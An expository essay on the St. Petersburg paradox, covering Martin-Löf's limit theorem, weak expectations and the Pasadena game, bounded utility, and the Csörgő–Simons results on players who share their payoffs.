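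If Paul doubles his stakes and pays interest on them, his expected net gain is zero in each game. Over an endless sequence he is nevertheless very likely to profit. At the same interest rate, the present value of his net gain is usually close to 4,100 ducats, and he loses overall only if V exceeds its own mean of 33.5 million. The tail formula puts the probability of this at about 1.7 in 10,000. (The ruin formula printed in Martin-Löf's paper gives twice this figure, because it leaves out a factor of 1/(2a).)

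The 2001 report compares this doubling strategy with what Martin-Löf calls the Stockholm game, in which Paul stakes 1 ducat on every toss and plays until he is 1 ducat ahead. He is certain to get ahead eventually with either strategy, but the expected wait is infinite in the Stockholm game and only two tosses with doubling. With interest, the total gain from repeated Stockholm games, suitably scaled, approaches a normal distribution centred on zero, and Paul is as likely to lose as to win.

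## Does the theorem say what an infinite expectation is worth?

Martin-Löf's theorem gives a price for a series of N games once Peter and Paul have agreed on an acceptable risk. This does not imply that a single game has a definite value. Whether a rational person's utility can grow without limit, as an infinite expected utility requires, is a separate question.

### From a long series to a single game

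The long-run average is the usual link between a series of games and a single game. If the average payoff S_N/N converges in probability, its limit is the game's weak expectation, which equals the ordinary expectation when that is finite. The St. Petersburg game has no finite weak expectation, because its average payoff grows with log2 N and eventually exceeds any fixed number with probability close to 1.

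Suppose Paul pays 40 ducats per game, Nicolaus Bernoulli's figure. He will very probably lose money in a single game. Playing 2^50 games would take about 36 million years at one game per second. Feller's price for that many games is 50 ducats per game, and by Martin-Löf's bound on the left tail, Paul's chance of an overall loss is below one in a billion.

At a fixed price of c ducats per game, Paul needs about 2^(c − 2.6) games for an even chance of profit, because the even-odds price is about 2.6 ducats above Feller's. Each extra ducat in the price doubles the number of games. At 100 ducats per game, he needs about 2 × 10^29.

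One can read Feller's price as the value of a single game only by adding an assumption. When N is a power of two, log2 N is the expectation of one game if Paul ignores every prize with a probability below 1/N. The French naturalist Buffon proposed a cut-off of this kind in 1777. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he chose 1/10,000 because that is roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 will die within a day, which such a man disregards. This cut-off leaves 13 prizes and makes the game worth 13 ducats, while a cut-off of one in a million would make it worth 19. N is the number of games the players choose to play in a series, but nothing in a single game determines the cut-off.

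### Weak expectations and the Pasadena game

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, suggests that the long-run payout from repeated play constrains the value of a single game. If Paul keeps paying slightly more than the weak expectation, he will very probably end up behind, and if he keeps paying slightly less, he will very probably end up ahead. The games are independent and identical, so it would be odd for a price to be wrong for all of them together but right for each one. Easwaran concludes that Paul should value a single game at its weak expectation.

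Easwaran was responding to the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004. Peter again tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss k, Paul receives 2^k/k ducats when k is odd and pays 2^k/k ducats when k is even. The expectation is then

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ...,

which adds up to ln 2, or about 0.69, in this order. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and so do the negative ones, so the sum depends on the order. Taking two negative terms after each positive one gives half of ln 2, and other orders give any number at all, or plus or minus infinity. Nover and Hájek imagine that someone writes the payoffs on cards, drops them and stacks them in a different order. The game is the same as before, so they see no reason to prefer one order of summation.

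Repeated play favours one order of the terms. In the Pasadena game, x times the chance of winning or losing more than x ducats tends to 0 as x grows, because the payoffs are divided by k. The game therefore meets Kolmogorov's condition, which the St. Petersburg game fails, and the average payoff stays close to the mean of payoffs cut off at N. The cut-off removes the largest payoffs and keeps the early terms of the series, whose sum approaches ln 2, so the weak expectation is ln 2. The average converges only in probability. Sprenger and Heesen (2011) report in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations* that Easwaran also proved that if play never stops, the average will almost surely reach arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values.

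The Altadena game is the Pasadena game with one extra ducat added to every payoff. Its ordinary expectation is also undefined, but its weak expectation is 1 + ln 2, so Easwaran's rule correctly ranks it higher. The rule does not cover every game whose ordinary expectation is undefined. In Paul Bartha's Arroyo game, the player alternately gains and loses k + 1 ducats as k increases, with probability 1/(k(k + 1)) for each k. Its expectation is the same alternating series as the Pasadena game's, but its large payoffs are too likely to satisfy Kolmogorov's condition, so it has no weak expectation.

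Easwaran's argument makes the paradox worse when applied to the St. Petersburg game. Paul is very likely to come out ahead at any fixed price if he plays for long enough, which suggests that one game is worth more than any finite sum. Hájek and Nover accept this conclusion for a different reason. The game is worth 10 ducats if Peter calls it off after ten tosses without a head, and each further toss he allows adds one ducat. The full game is at least as good as every one of these shortened games, so it is worth more than any finite sum.

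### Fine's result and the objections to weak expectations

The standard axioms of expected utility do not force this conclusion. Fine (2008), in *Evaluating the Pasadena, Altadena, and St Petersburg Gambles*, showed that one can assign any finite values to the three games without contradicting one's preferences between games with finite expectations. The axioms relate the value of a lottery to the values of its prizes. Any lottery that offers a positive chance of winning a St. Petersburg game also has an infinite expectation, so the values of games with finite expectations do not constrain its value.

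This does not conflict with the argument that a value of x would have to satisfy x = 1 + x, because that argument depends on the assumption that doubling every prize doubles the value of the game. The axioms require only that x equal 1 plus half the value of the doubled game. If Paul values the original game at 20 ducats, he must value the doubled game at 38 rather than 40, which is strange but consistent.

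Fine's result also allows Paul to prefer the Pasadena game to the Altadena game, even though the Altadena game pays a ducat more however the coin falls. In *Complex Expectations*, Hájek and Nover (2008) treat this as a reductio of the standard theory and call for new axioms. Their objection is convincing about the Altadena game, since a theory of rational choice should rule out preferring a game that pays less in every case. But a rule can rank the two games correctly without putting a price on either.

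In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that the weak expectation can be a very poor measure of the value of a single play. A capped St. Petersburg game, in which Peter pays nothing if the first head comes after toss 1,000, raises a similar worry. Its expectation and weak expectation are both 1,000 ducats, but Paul wins at most 4 ducats three quarters of the time and would need something like 2^1000 games before his average came near 1,000. But anyone who maximises expected value already has to value the capped game at 1,000 ducats, so it counts against ordinary expectations as much as against weak ones.

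Sprenger and Heesen raise an objection specific to weak expectations. A series of Pasadena games gives an average near ln 2 only with high probability, so the rule works only if Paul may neglect the remaining outcomes, whose probability is below some small ε. But then he could equally neglect the worst averages, with total probability below ε. The remaining averages would have a lower limit but no upper limit, and their expectation would be infinite. If he neglected the best averages instead, the game would become infinitely bad. A defender could insist on treating both ends alike, but Sprenger and Heesen reply that this assumes one way of neglecting outcomes is privileged, which is the point in dispute.

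They do find a use for weak expectations if utility is bounded, meaning that no amount of money can raise it above a certain level. Suppose several people have bounded, continuous utilities that always increase with money. Each is offered the average payoff of N games and names the sure sum that would be equally good. If the game has a weak expectation, all these sums approach it as N grows. This happens because, when N is large, the average is close to the weak expectation with probability at least 1 − ε, and the remaining outcomes can change expected utility by at most ε times a fixed constant. The same people may disagree about a single game, because how they value it depends on how much they care about extreme payoffs.

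This theorem does not apply to the St. Petersburg game, which has no weak expectation. But Martin-Löf's calculation does give the value of a single game for one bounded utility, u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/R). The number R sets the scale on which extra money stops mattering. The sure sum with the same expected utility as one game is

−R ln E(e^(−X/R)).

For R = 2^n, the calculation behind the limit theorem still works if e^(it2^k) is replaced by e^(−2^k), and it gives a value of about n + 0.11 ducats when n is large. The value is about 10.2 ducats for R = 1,024 and 20.1 ducats for R = 2^20. Someone with this utility would pay nearly as much for one game as Feller charges per game in a series of N = R games. The theorem doesn't determine R, which depends on Paul's own preferences.

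### Must utility have a limit?

Without such a limit, the paradox also arises for utility. Suppose the utility of x ducats is log2 x, which increases slowly but has no upper bound. If Peter changes the prizes to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 ducats and so on, their utilities are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite. As *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) points out, even a tiny fraction of such a lottery is then better than any sure payment.

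Martin-Löf's theorem is about numbers, so it holds for utilities as well as ducats, provided that the total utility of successive prizes is the sum of their individual utilities. The average utility per game over N games then grows like log2 N, and a single game again has no finite weak expectation.

The main formal argument for a limit on value rests on the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. If Paul prefers C to B and B to A, the axiom requires some lottery between A and C that he finds as good as B. Let A be 1 ducat, B be 2 ducats and C be something of infinite value. A lottery with any chance of C, however small, is then better than B. With no chance of C, he gets only A, which is worse than B, so no lottery matches B. Someone who accepts the axiom therefore cannot give any option infinite value, but the Stanford Encyclopedia observes that a person offered the St. Petersburg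 game might see this as a reason to reject the axiom.

Sprenger and Heesen also give an intuitive argument for bounding utility, which they take from the economist Robert Aumann. If utility is unbounded, a rational person would give up a long and happy life for a 1 in 10^100 chance of something even better, and lose everything otherwise. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, objects that bounding utility changes how people must rank options even when every expectation is finite. He instead uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with many different infinite values. In this system, 1 + 1 + 1 + ... equals an infinite number ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + ... equals 2ω. Infinite expectations can then be compared more finely, but Paul still can't use an infinite value to decide how many ducats to pay.

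### Ranking games with infinite expectations

Ranking two games may require only the difference between them. In 2008, Mark Colyvan proposed taking the difference in payoff for each possible sequence of tosses and averaging these differences. If one game always pays a ducat more than the St. Petersburg game, the average difference is one ducat, although both expectations are infinite. Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne, in *Decision Theory without Finite Standard Expected Value* (2016), endorsed, combined and extended this proposal and Easwaran's.

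Colyvan's method works well when the same tosses decide both games. If separate coins decide them, the difference between two St. Petersburg payoffs has neither an ordinary nor a weak expectation. Csörgő and Simons compare the probability distributions instead. For payoffs U and V, they calculate

E[U, V] = ∫ (P(U > x) − P(V > x)) dx.

This equals E(U) − E(V) when both expectations are finite, and it can be finite when both are infinite.

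Suppose two players each play one game, with payoffs X_1 and X_2, and agree beforehand to split the total equally. Their chances of receiving more than a given sum are as follows.

| Ducats | Chance of receiving more when playing alone | Chance of receiving more when sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 25% | 43.8% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 23.4% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 12.1% |

Sharing is stochastically dominant: for any amount, a player who shares is at least as likely to receive that much or more as one who plays alone. If the two payoffs differ, the larger is at least twice the smaller, and each player receives half of each. If they are equal, each player receives that amount. Csörgő and Simons show that the main part of the share, which is half the larger payoff or the common payoff, has exactly the distribution of a single St. Petersburg payoff. For example, the main part is 2 ducats if both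 payoffs are 2, which has probability 1/4, or if one is 4 and the other is 2, which also has probability 1/4. The total probability is 1/2, the same as the probability of winning 2 ducats in a single game.

Half the smaller payoff is therefore a bonus. The chance that the smaller payoff is 2^k and the other is larger is 2 × 2^-k × 2^-k, and the bonus is then 2^(k−1) ducats. Each k contributes 2^-k to the expected bonus, which adds up to

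1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 ducat.

Both players gain this ducat of added value, although Peter pays out the same total. This would be impossible if the expectations were finite, because half the total would then have the same expectation as a single payoff.

Four players can first share in pairs, which gives each a St. Petersburg payoff plus a bonus worth 1 ducat. Sharing between the pairs then adds another ducat. Each further doubling does the same, so equal sharing among N = 2^n players adds n = log2 N ducats. This equals Feller's price per game, but here it is an exact difference between two infinite expectations for a fixed number of games. Csörgő and Simons also found that E[S_N/N − log2 N, W_γ] = 0 for every N, where γ is determined by N, so the centred average and its approximating limit law never differ in this sense.

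Equal sharing among three players breaks the pattern. A player who shares has a 12.5 per cent chance of receiving just 2 ducats, compared with 50 per cent alone, but the chance of receiving less than 8 ducats rises from 75 to 76.2 per cent. The two distribution functions cross infinitely often, because a third of a power of two is never a power of two. The sum of their differences up to x = b keeps moving between about 1.5 and 1.67 ducats as b grows, so E[S_3/3, X_1] does not exist.

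Csörgő and Simons conclude that three players have no rational justification for sharing equally. The advantages and disadvantages of sharing each add up to infinity, so their combined total depends on the order in which one adds them, as in the Pasadena game. This answers the objection that the running total stays near or above 1.5 ducats, which seems to favour sharing.

Three players can still gain by sharing unequally. If each gives half of his payoff to each of the other two, everyone gains 1 ducat. If each keeps half and gives a quarter to each of the others, everyone gains 1.5 ducats, the most they can achieve. In general, the added value exists exactly when every share is zero or a power of two, and it equals the entropy of the shares, −Σ p_j log2 p_j. For any number of players N, the added value of the best such scheme is within 0.09 ducats of log2 N. Under that scheme, each player's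 payoff minus the added value converges in distribution to Martin-Löf's W_1 as N increases through all whole numbers, not only along a subsequence.

*Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) leaves open the question of which three-way sharing schemes are stochastically better than playing alone. Csörgő and Simons's theorem appears to answer it. If a scheme were better at every level, the running total of the differences would never fall, and since it is bounded, it would converge. Their theorem allows convergence only when every share is zero or a power of two, and they prove that all such schemes are stochastically better than playing alone.

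With a biased coin, sharing can have a finite added value without being better at every level. In *Generalized n-Paul paradox*, Kevei considers a coin that lands tails with probability 1/3 and prizes of 3, 9, 27 ducats and so on. Three players who share equally gain 2 ducats each, but neither sharing nor playing alone stochastically dominates the other. Whether they should share therefore depends on how they weigh different payoffs. With a fair coin and suitable shares, anyone who prefers more money to less has a reason to share.

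These comparisons rank ways of playing but don't set a price for any of them. If V is a sure payment of c ducats, E[X, V] is infinite for every c, so the same integral that values sharing at one ducat puts a single game infinitely far above any fixed sum. Stochastic dominance alone, by contrast, leaves some choices between a game and a fixed sum open. Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) discusses a rule that excludes an option only if another dominates it, and finds that Paul may choose either the Pasadena game or a sure 100 units. Under the same rule, two St. Petersburg players should split their winnings, but Paul may accept or refuse a single game at any price above 2 ducats.
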